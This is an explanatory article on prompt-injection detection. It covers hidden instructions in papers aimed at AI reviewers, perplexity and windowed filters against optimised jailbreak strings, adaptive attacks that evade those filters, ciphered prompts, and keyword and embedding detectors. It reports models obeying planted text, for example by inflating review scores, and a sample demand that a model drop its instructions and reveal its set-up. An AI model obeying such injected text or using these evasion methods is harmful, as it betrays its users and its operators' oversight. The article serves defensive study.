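# Detecting prompt injection with perplexity filters and semantic analysis, and why long documents defeat it

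## What a prompt injection detector does and how its errors are counted

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an instruction that neither its user nor its operator (whoever built the application around the model) gave. The text can be in an email, a web page, a résumé, a scientific paper or anything else the model reads. The term dates from 2022. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), still called prompt injection an unsolved problem of architecture (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

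One defence against prompt injection is a detector, a program that looks for the planted text before the model acts on it. It scores a text and flags it as injected when the score passes a threshold. Early detectors measured perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts the text, while later ones analyse the text's meaning or the requests it contains. All of them sometimes miss injections and sometimes flag harmless text, and the same detector can look excellent or useless depending on which error one counts.

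### Why planted text can pass for an instruction

An application built on a language model sends the model a single prompt. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, write that prompt as *s* ⊕ *x*, where *s* is the instruction, *x* is the data to work on, and ⊕ joins two strings end to end. The model *f* returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). An attacker can change *x* but not *s*, and replaces *x* with an altered version, *x̃*, so that *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*) accomplishes the attacker's task instead of the user's.

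The swap can work because the model has no separate channel for instructions. It reads one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, whoever wrote them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. For a language model, David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can put markers around the data, train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions, or run a detector. David C describes all three as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data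 to a technology that lacks one, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

### A sentence hidden in a paper

Suppose a peer reviewer gives a chatbot a submitted paper, *x*, and a request to assess it, *s*. The paper's author has added a sentence in tiny white type, invisible to a human reader, that tells any AI reviewer to give a high score. Software that extracts the text from the PDF discards colour and size, so the model receives this sentence in the same form as the rest. The paper is the host document, the otherwise ordinary text that carries the injection.

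In 2025 reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints with such instructions, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) sorted 18 such manuscripts by the instructions they contained: ten had prompts for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, two for both, and three for a review that followed a supplied outline, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. In November 2026 Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) described another hidden prompt, which the research sleuth Nick Brown found inside a figure by searching the PDF for one telltale word. A published article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* also contained a hidden prompt, and its publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it for breaching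 editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

How well the attack works depends on the model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, took 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and planted four instructions copied from real manuscripts, one at a time. One of the four raised DeepSeek-Chat's average rating from 7.06 to 9.86 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 7.03 to 8.94, but GPT-5's only from 5.73 to 5.93. Another instruction, which supplied an outline for the review, worked best on GPT-5 and raised its average to 6.97. The attack's success also depends on the software around the model, because a system that looked at images of the pages would not have received the white text.

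The usual summary of such results is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of injected inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. It needs a definition of success and a comparison with clean inputs. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests on long documents, counts a rating of 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale as success. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave such ratings to 3% of clean papers and to all of the injected ones, so the injection clearly caused the change. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial in which GPT-4o rated two papers that ICLR had rejected. With no hidden prompt, the model gave them average ratings of 8.3 and 8, so high ratings with a hidden prompt would have been little evidence that the prompt worked.

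Some ways of gaming an AI reviewer are not prompt injections. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) raised ratings by 1.31 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 for GPT 5.4 Mini just by having the abstract reworded. A detector that looks for instructions would find none in such an abstract. Rewording is also not an injection under the 2023 definition from Liu and colleagues, since the model still performs the task its user set. The International Conference on Machine Learning's *Peer-review Ethics* is broader. It covers any specially crafted text that an author inserts to manipulate a language model, which could arguably include a reworded abstract.

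### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The attack in the example is an indirect prompt injection, because the author never interacts with the reviewer's chatbot and instead places the injection in material the model reads while working. In a direct injection, the attacker is the application's user and types text meant to override the operator's instructions.

Jailbreaking, unlike prompt injection, is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model itself, for instance to get an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", objected in a blog post to people using the term for jailbreaking. By his test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted text to untrusted text. A hidden request for a good review is not a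 jailbreak, because models are allowed to praise papers and the only thing wrong with the request is who made it.

Many people in the field ignore the distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection. OWASP's list of top risks and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out. Vendors also promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. A customer can end up using a jailbreak filter to check web pages for injected instructions, which it wasn't designed to detect.

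Meta's labels for Prompt Guard, a small downloadable detector, illustrate this confusion between jailbreaks and injections. The first version had a separate label for each. On the download page for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the sample "jailbreak" is a demand that the model drop its instructions and reveal its hidden set-up, while the sample "injection" is a polite request that the model recommend one product over all others. Meta advised developers to apply only the jailbreak label to what users type, but both labels to third-party content, which isn't expected to contain anything resembling a prompt. Meta dropped the injection label from the second version, having found it "too broad to be useful". According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, the detector now labels a text malicious only if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, which the polite product request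 doesn't do. Yet Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still presents the model as a detector of both attacks, and its sample code calls the scoring function `get_jailbreak_score`.

### Where a detector sits and what can follow a flag

In the peer-review example, the detector sits between the software that extracts the paper's text and the model that writes the review. It returns a score for the paper before the text reaches the reviewing model. Detection checks whether a text contains an injection, without changing the model that reads it. Prevention changes the model, or the way the application calls it, so that the model continues with the user's task even when an injection gets through.

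When the detector flags a document, the application can block it, which is simple but shuts out a legitimate document if the flag is wrong. It can also warn the model, or remove the suspect passage and send on the rest. Zhou and colleagues compared warning with removal, using DeepSeek-Chat and papers whose injections had pushed the average rating to 10.00.

- In the first arrangement the reviewing model searched for injections and scored the paper in one go, under a warning not to follow any it found. It detected 99% of them, and the average fell to 7.27, close to the 7.06 that clean papers received. The average hid a lot, though: 25 papers still landed more than 1.5 points above their own clean rating, and 17 landed more than 1.5 points below it.
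- In the second, a separate detector ran first and the software removed whatever it found. Detection dropped to 88%, then rose to 97% once the researchers added the reviewer's role to the detector's prompt. Only three papers kept an inflated rating, and none lost more than 1.5 points.

The remaining option is to pass the case to a person, which may be better when a detector's score could lead to a severe penalty. ICML, for example, can reject every submission by an author for a prompt injection in one of them, whether or not the co-authors knew. For its 2026 conference, ICML ran detectors over the submissions and told reviewers who suspected an injection to report it to the organisers and continue reviewing as normal.

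A person can also ask who planted the text. To catch reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model, the ICML organisers put hidden instructions in every submitted PDF for any model to work two randomly chosen phrases into its review. In trials most models complied more than 80% of the time, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), and the scheme caught 795 reviews, each of which a human checked. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did much the same later that year. One of its reviewers, the computer scientist Sören Auer, found the hidden text, assumed the authors had written it, and initially rejected their paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Even a perfect detector would not have protected those authors, because the injection was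 real even though they had nothing to do with it.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

A detector is a function *D* that takes a text *x* and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold *t*, and the application flags *x* if *D*(*x*) is greater than *t*. Some software has a built-in threshold that it doesn't state. For example, Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Prompt Guard* describes a wrapper that returns the probability that a text is malicious and marks the text as passing if "benign" is the more likely of the two classes, which amounts to a threshold of one half.

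Counting a detector's errors requires a set of texts already known to be clean or injected. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean texts that the detector wrongly flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of injected texts that it misses. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of injected texts that it catches, which equals one minus the FNR. The invented counts below are for a detector run on 100 injected papers and 1,000 clean ones.

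| Threshold | Injected, flagged | Injected, missed | Clean, flagged | Clean, passed | Recall | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 200 | 800 | 98% | 2% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 950 | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 990 | 70% | 30% | 1% |

The three rows show the same detector at different thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 wrongly flags 40 fewer clean papers but misses 20 more injected ones. Lowering it to 0.2 instead catches eight more injections but adds 150 false alarms. The FPR is the share of clean texts that are flagged, so it doesn't measure what share of flags are wrong. That share rises as attacks get rarer.

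Plotting recall against FPR for every possible threshold gives a curve from the bottom left corner (flag nothing) to the top right (flag everything). The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes it in one number, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen injected text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the three points in the table to the two corners with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.97.

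That sounds excellent, and it should reassure nobody who can only tolerate a 1% FPR. The strip of the graph from 0 to 1% FPR can add at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector can do terribly there and still report a fine AUC. Meta's own figures contain a striking case. On a private benchmark of English jailbreaks, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the larger version of its successor 0.998, a gap that looks like rounding. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR, Meta measured a recall of 21.2% for the first and 97.5% for the second. (The test covered direct jailbreaks, so neither figure is a recall for instructions buried in a paper.)

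An injection that the detector misses can still fail, because the model may ignore it. Zhou and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, one revised in response to the defence, against the setup in which one model both searched and scored. Detection fell from 99 of 100 papers to 24. Of the 76 papers that got past, 25 gained more than 1.5 points over their clean rating, as did five of the flagged papers. If a gain of that size counts as success, the FNR across the 100 papers was 76% and the ASR was 30%.

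## Perplexity filters since 2023: what they catch and what they miss

The first perplexity filters date from 2023 and targeted jailbreaks, not instructions hidden in documents. Andy Zou and colleagues had just published a program that searches for a string of tokens that will get a chat model to answer a forbidden request when added to it. The strings it found were gibberish, which a human reader would spot at once. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, so it can be used to measure the same oddness as a number, called perplexity.

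A perplexity filter takes little compute, needs no collection of known attacks, and is still used in defences published in 2026. It detects gibberish well, but the first tests already showed that it misses almost all attacks written in ordinary sentences.

### Perplexity, worked on five tokens

Let a text consist of *n* tokens, *x*₁ to *xₙ*. For each token, a language model gives a probability *p* based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of the text is

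PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all *n* tokens and log is the natural logarithm. The quantity −log *p* is near zero for a token the model predicted with confidence and grows as the token gets less likely. The formula averages that quantity over the text, and the exponential then undoes the logarithm.

Take the sentence "The paper is well written", and suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives them these invented probabilities:

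| Token | Probability | −log *p* |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| paper | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| is | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| well | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| written | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 6.91 and averages 1.38, so the perplexity is exp(1.38), or about 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as good as a random pick among four tokens. If "giraffe" replaced "written" and had a probability of 0.000005, its −log *p* would be 12.2 and the average would rise to 3.68. One absurd word in five would thus raise the perplexity tenfold, to about 40. If every token had a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity would be exactly 1,000, however long the text.

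A text's perplexity depends on the model that scores it. Many filters use GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019 that anyone can run. Others score text with the model they protect. A threshold that suits one scoring model may not suit another.

### Why optimised strings score high, and how a filter uses that

Zou's program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with a meaningless filler string and repeatedly swaps its tokens, keeping the swaps that make the target model more likely to comply. The search doesn't reward grammar or sense, so the tokens in the finished string are hard to predict from the ones before them, and nearly all have a tiny probability. Attack text produced by an automated search like this is called an optimised string.

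The plain filter uses the perplexity of the whole text as its score and flags anything above the threshold.

The windowed filter looks for an odd stretch inside a text that may be normal overall:

1. Compute −log *p* for every token, predicting each one from everything before it, as usual.
2. Cut the tokens into consecutive windows of, say, ten.
3. Average −log *p* within each window.
4. Flag the text if the worst window exceeds the threshold.

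Measuring perplexity over windows keeps a short string from disappearing into the average of a long text. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a defence for search engines that rank items with a language model, still runs GPT-2 over ten-token windows for this reason. The threshold for windows has to be higher than the one for whole texts, since even clean writing contains ten strange tokens in a row somewhere.

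### The two studies of 2023

For *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 attack prompts with Zou's program, each a harmful request followed by a string. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of these and, for comparison, about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, including people's messages to GPT-4, reading-comprehension passages, reasoning problems and requests about Python code. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Excluding those that still ended in the search's starting filler, all were above 200.

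The difficulty was that some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Most of those prompts were very short, but an attack has to be longer because it contains a whole request plus the adversarial string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length in tokens, using LightGBM, a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

They measured success with the F2 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are right) and gives recall the greater weight:

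F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

| Method | F2, all attacks | F2, optimised attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 optimised attacks in the test set. Those counts and the F2 score imply at most about two false alarms among roughly 26,000 clean prompts. This is a strong result, but the clean test prompts came from the same seven sources as the training prompts, so it may not hold for other traffic.

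The test set also contained 23 hand-written jailbreaks, and the classifier missed every one because they read like normal prose and GPT-2 scored them that way. The classifier reached its headline figure of 94.2% only because these made up just 23 of the 382 attacks in the test. If half the attacks had been hand-written, it would have missed half of all attacks.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the plain and windowed filters on five open chat models of six or seven billion parameters. They set the plain filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English without adversarial strings. For the windowed filter, they used ten-token windows and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in the same collection. Both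 filters were meant to catch adversarial strings, so by design neither stops a harmful request typed in plain English without one.

At that job they were close to perfect. The windowed filter caught every optimised attack on every model, and the plain filter let through 1% on one model and none on the others. The cost showed up when Jain and colleagues ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions with nothing wrong with them:

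| Model | Clean prompts flagged, plain filter | Clean prompts flagged, windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The FPR varied widely around its average, and the windowed filter flagged more than six times as many clean prompts with Guanaco as with ChatGLM. Some of that spread probably comes from the threshold, which Jain and colleagues based on the single AdvBench prompt with the highest perplexity. They called losing one benign query in ten untenable and suggested that a flag trigger a further check instead of a refusal.

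### The adaptive test, and why it looked hopeful

An attacker who knows about the filter will try to get under it. To simulate this, Jain and colleagues changed what the search program minimises:

loss = (1 − α) × (distance from the harmful answer) + α × (log perplexity of the string)

When α is zero, this is the original attack. As α rises, the search produces more natural text that is somewhat less effective at controlling the model.

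Even a modest α produced strings that nearly always passed the plain filter. The windowed filter still caught about 80% of them at the same setting, which was also the largest α before the attack became ineffective. By then, a harmful request succeeded about as often with a string as without one. With ten-token windows, between 17% and 32% of attacks passed the filter, depending on the length of the string.

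Researchers had studied this kind of contest for years in image recognition, where attackers repeatedly broke the detectors. Pixel values change smoothly, so a search can make small adjustments that fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. Text is harder to search because each change replaces a whole token. Jain and colleagues estimate that the search already takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. In their tests, they limited the attacker to 513,000 model runs, the budget Zou's team had used. A filter that multiplies the computation required is worth having even if an attacker could break it in principle, so defenders seemed to be in a better position than they had been in image recognition.

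They hedged this, writing that the defence succeeds with "currently available optimizers". The hope rested on the weaknesses of the search programs of 2023 rather than on any property that an attack text must have. The hand-written jailbreaks in the other study had already shown that a person can write an effective attack with normal perplexity, so nothing prevents a program from finding one.

### Attacks that read like ordinary text

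Better search programs soon followed. AutoDAN builds its string one token at a time and rewards readability at each step, and AdvPrompter trains a small language model to write the strings. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 attacks from five such programs, including 200 from GCG. They chose 1,012 clean prompts whose perplexities followed the same distribution as those of attacks from three programs designed for fluency. Across six open models, whole-text perplexity had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51, about the same as random guessing.

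The researchers produced that result by matching the perplexities of the two sets, so it doesn't estimate how well a plain filter would do on real traffic. Still, they could match them only because many real questions have perplexities in the same range as the attacks. The windowed filter did better on the same prompts, with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.91 at the best window size for each model, because even a fluent string has some short stretches where perplexity rises.

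Hand-written jailbreaks leave none that a filter can use. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran a perplexity filter with ten-token windows on 100 jailbreaks, most of them from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. They tried five thresholds and six models, which makes 3,000 decisions, and the filter never fired. (The average ASR in their results nonetheless went down, from 13.3% without a defence to 11.5% with the filter. A filter that blocked nothing can't have caused that, so the difference gives some idea of how much these rates move by chance.)

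All of these tests used jailbreaks. The most useful evidence on indirect injection comes from *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). In its tests, the user asks Gemini to deal with an email containing planted instructions, which are meant to make it send the user's passport number to the attacker. Three automated attacks wrote these instructions. Beam Search adds a suffix of random-looking tokens, as GCG does. Actor Critic and TAP use language models to draft and revise a message in natural language.

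The filter scored only the retrieved email. Its threshold was set to give a 1% false positive rate on 1,000 spam emails that contained no injection. At that threshold, it detected 75% of the Beam Search injections against an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those against Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the Actor Critic or TAP injections against either model.

Shi and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 2.0, this time with the injection in a calendar invitation, and reported the attack success rate instead of the detection rate. They counted an attack as successful only if the model leaked the number and the filter did not flag the attack.

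| Attack | Text | ASR, no filter | ASR with filter, attack made without it | ASR with filter, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | random-looking tokens | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic | fluent | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP | fluent | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The Beam Search result is surprising because the filter had caught about 70% of these injections on the older models but now made almost no difference. This is probably partly because the detection rate covers all the injections an attack produced, while the ASR in the table is for the single most successful one. A filter can therefore catch most of a batch and still miss the most effective injection. The drop for Actor Critic is surprising for the opposite reason, since Shi and colleagues expected the filter to be useful only against Beam Search. Perhaps the search just found weaker messages that time.

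In the last column, two of the three adaptive attacks did worse than the versions made without knowledge of the filter. Shi and colleagues suspect this is because the filter gave the search program a poor signal to follow, not because it made the model safer. An attacker can still use whichever version works better, which for TAP has a 99.8% success rate.

The best window size differed between experiments. In Google's data, a window of 20 tokens worked best, detecting 90.5% of Beam Search injections at a 1% FPR. Jain and colleagues got their best results with ten. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that the best size varied from one to 15 depending on the model, and that windows of 20 did consistently worse because they mixed the attack with too much of the clean text around it. A small window is more sensitive to short attacks, but also to short stretches of unusual but harmless text, so the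 best size depends on what the attacker writes, which the operator can't control.

### Clean text that scores high

Perplexity measures how rare a text is relative to one model's training data. Attack strings optimised by a search program have high perplexity, but so do part numbers, and perplexity alone can't distinguish the two.

Alon and Kamfonas found that the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity scores were single words and short phrases, particularly ones with code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, irregular symbols or words from languages other than English. Programmers make up the names of variables and functions, so the first appearance of a name in code is nearly unpredictable. Web addresses often end in an identifier that a server generated at random. In a formula, many different symbols could correctly come next, so the model spreads its probability over all of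 them. Even an ordinary sentence in Turkish scores high because the scoring model, GPT-2, learned mostly from English web pages.

Short messages are also a problem, because one unlikely token dominates an average over only three or four tokens and raises the perplexity. A single-token message, such as "Yes" or "thanks", has no earlier token to predict it from, and the software that Alon and Kamfonas used returned no perplexity for it. Repetition lowers perplexity, because recurring text is easy to predict.

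In a chat, message length helps separate these cases, as it did in the two-number classifier. It helps much less with documents, because a web page or an email is long whether or not it contains an injection. It may well also include links, code and a few names in another script. For this reason, Shi and colleagues warn that no single threshold and window size may fit texts on different topics. Their own 1% FPR was for spam emails. A software company that applied the same threshold to bug reports could expect more false alarms, possibly many more. A windowed filter would be the more prone to them of the two, because one long web address can fill a ten-token window.

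*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested whether perplexity, computed with a Llama 2 model, could detect misleading passages planted in the collections that question-answering systems search. In a collection for general questions, clean passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while planted passages had a mean of 12.2 and a standard deviation of 2.1. The planted passages fell in the middle of the normal range, if anything toward the predictable end, and the outliers were all clean passages. Perplexity therefore separated the two groups barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.548.

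In a second collection, whose questions require combining several passages, the AUC was higher, at 0.760, but the two means were 13.3 and 13.1 and the distributions still overlapped heavily. In a third, on finance, the usual filter missed every planted passage. Reversing the rule there to flag text that is too predictable would, according to *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, remove the most reliable legitimate passages.

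*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) found much the same with web pages reworded to rank higher in AI search results. The rewording keeps the facts and need not contain any instruction, so this isn't necessarily prompt injection. Without a filter, 345 manipulated pages reached the top five results over a full set of queries. A GPT-2 filter removed eight of them, but it also removed other pages, and four more manipulated pages moved up into the gaps, leaving 341.

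### Finer measurements: tokens, shifts and characters

Several groups have tried to get more out of token probabilities than a single average. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, label each token as normal or adversarial. A single improbable token means little, since it may just be part of a surname, so their method also considers neighbouring tokens and favours unbroken runs of suspicious ones. The output can be a heat map over the text, which helps an application find the suspect passage, remove it and send on the rest.

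Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for the point at which a text changes character. They use the entropy of each prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it favours one or two. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the operator's fixed instructions and record the median entropy and the typical deviation from it. This is the baseline.
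2. For each token of the user's message, compute *Z*, the number of typical deviations by which its entropy exceeds the baseline.
3. Keep a running total *W*. Add each new *Z* to it, and reset it to zero whenever it would go negative.
4. Raise an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold. The attack probably began just after the last reset.

If the values of *Z* are 0.5, −1.0, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, then *W* is 0.5, 0, 0.8, 1.9 and 2.8. With a threshold of 2.5, the alarm goes off at the fifth token and marks the third as the start, though no single value of *Z* is remarkable. Statisticians have used running totals like this since the 1950s to catch small, persistent changes, and a fluent attack string seems to cause that sort of change.

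On the matched prompts described above, the running total had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.91. Its F1 score (like F2, but with equal weight on precision and recall) was higher than the best windowed filter's on all six models, though on one the lead was 0.001. It was much better at locating the attack. With Llama-2-7B, 80% of its alarms fell inside the attack string, against 17% to 46% for windows of various sizes. The advantage comes more from the running total than from the entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues used plain −log *p* instead of entropy, the running total's F1 score on that model rose from 0.82 to 0.87, while single-token windows on the same numbers scored 0.73.

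The remaining alarms, about 20%, were on clean prompts. Since the benchmark had as many clean prompts as attacks, the FPR was roughly 20%. The clean prompts were deliberately hard, so the rate might be lower on ordinary traffic, but 20% is far too high for an email assistant. The method has also only been tested on strings at the end of a user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave indirect injection to future work. It would be harder to detect because the text of a web page changes character at every menu, quotation and block of code.

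*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes a related way to find instructions embedded in a longer document, which is to treat the per-token scores as a signal, like a sound recording, and use a Fourier transform to look for the sharp spike that foreign text might cause. Nobody had built it when the proposal came out, so there are no detection rates to report. The proposal assumes that clean documents produce a smooth signal, but code and web addresses can cause spikes in clean documents too.

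*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) measures the average number of characters per token, which takes even less compute because it doesn't require probabilities. The method is meant to detect text in a cipher or an encoding, which some models can decode and follow although a safety filter in front of them can't read it. The vocabulary of a tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, is built by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur together most often in a large sample of text, until common words are single tokens. Enciphered words are not in that sample, so the tokeniser splits them into shorter tokens. A 613-character English passage took 128 tokens (4.8 characters per token), but 294 tokens (2.1 characters per token) when written in a simple letter-shift cipher.

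Zychlinski and Kainan applied five encodings to about 20,000 English prompts and tried the tokenisers of four current model families. The best threshold was between 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser, and it separated encoded from ordinary prompts with at least 99.1% accuracy in every case. Perplexity alone, computed with small models, did not separate the two cleanly on the same data. Calculating characters per token also adds almost no computation, because the application has to tokenise the text anyway. A version with a sliding window of five tokens can find an encoded passage inside normal text.

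The method can mistake ordinary Chinese and Arabic for encoded text, because they also have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan address this with a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, which splits a single Chinese character into several pieces. Decoding each piece separately and adding up the lengths gives a total greater than the length of the original text, whereas the two are equal for text in the Latin alphabet, encoded or not. The detector can therefore use this comparison to identify the script and exempt Chinese and Arabic from the character count. The comparison does not help with encoded text that belongs in a document, such as the random identifiers in web addresses, and the tests included no such documents.

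An instruction in plain English has normal perplexity and a normal number of characters per token. These measures are a quick way to check for text that no person would write, and current systems use them roughly for that purpose. *SCI-Defense* uses its windowed filter alongside other checks, including a language-model judge meant to detect manipulative persuasion. A gibberish attack contains no persuasion for the judge to detect.

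## Classifiers and language-model judges that read for meaning, 2023 to 2026

An injection in ordinary English has ordinary token probabilities, so a detector has to catch it by its meaning or the instructions it contains. Semantic detectors do this, and since 2023 developers have built them from phrase lists, text converted to vectors, small fine-tuned models, and general language models that act as judges.

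All of these methods can catch a blunt command to ignore earlier instructions, so a milder case shows their differences better. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page of headphone reviews, and the page contains the polite sample injection that Meta published with Prompt Guard, which asks the model to "make sure to recommend this product over all others". An enthusiastic reviewer might write nearly the same thing for human readers.

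### Keyword lists

Rebuff, an open-source tool that LangChain presented on its blog in May 2023, first checks the input for phrases typical of attacks. According to *Can we solve prompt injection now?* (2024), it builds these phrases by combining verbs, adjectives, prepositions and objects that are common in attacks. For example, four verbs, three adjectives and two objects make 24 phrases.

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested a similar filter built from regular expressions, search patterns that allow some variation. The filter removes or replaces any text that matches.

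Matching takes almost no computation, but it only finds wordings that somebody thought to list. The headphone sentence matches none of Maloyan and Namiot's patterns. The patterns can also match harmless text. One, as printed, matches "give" followed by "a", so the filter would remove words from a review of headphones that "give a clear sound". Researchers call this over-defence, which means flagging harmless text because it contains words common in attacks.

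### Embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers with a fixed length. Its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

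A similarity detector stores the vectors of known attacks, compares each new text with all of them, and uses the highest cosine similarity as the text's score. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three. If a stored attack is (0.8, 0.6, 0), a paraphrase of it at (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.96, and the headphone sentence at (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector flags the paraphrase, which a keyword list might well have missed. The headphone sentence passes unless the collection contains something similar, because it is closer in meaning to shopping advice than to most attacks.

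Rebuff can add to its collection automatically by putting a secret "canary" word in the operator's instructions. If the word appears in the model's answer, the instructions have leaked, and Rebuff stores the vector of the input responsible. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, compared Rebuff with two other open-source tools, Vigil and LLM Guard, on 11,000 inputs designed to extract the operator's instructions and 1,000 harmless ones. They found the canary checks in Rebuff and Vigil ineffective even against these leaks. Overall, they recommended Vigil where false alarms must be rare and Rebuff for average needs. A canary also couldn't catch the headphone sentence, which biases a recommendation without leaking the instructions.

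Developers can also train a classifier on the vectors. Ayub and Majumdar (2024) did this in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, using 467,057 direct prompts, 23.5% of them malicious. They tried three embedding models, whose vectors had 384, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers. When they projected the vectors onto a plane, the malicious and benign prompts did not separate clearly, and logistic regression, which looks for a flat boundary, had an AUC of at most 0.637. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote, did best, with an AUC of 0.764 on the longest vectors.

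Their comparison with existing detectors needs care. For a model from the security company Protect AI, they report 99.1% recall and 75.8% precision but an AUC of 0.511. On a test set with 23.5% attacks, that recall and precision would imply an AUC of at least 0.89. The figures are consistent if they treated clean prompts as the positive class and computed the AUC from yes-or-no decisions. In that case, the model let nearly all prompts through and caught about 3% of the attacks. By similar arithmetic, the random forest's precision and recall (both about 87%) look like averages over the two classes, and it probably caught around 56% of attacks at an FPR of about 4%. Nearly all the prompts came from one public dataset, so the results for both models may not carry over to other text.

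### Fine-tuned encoders

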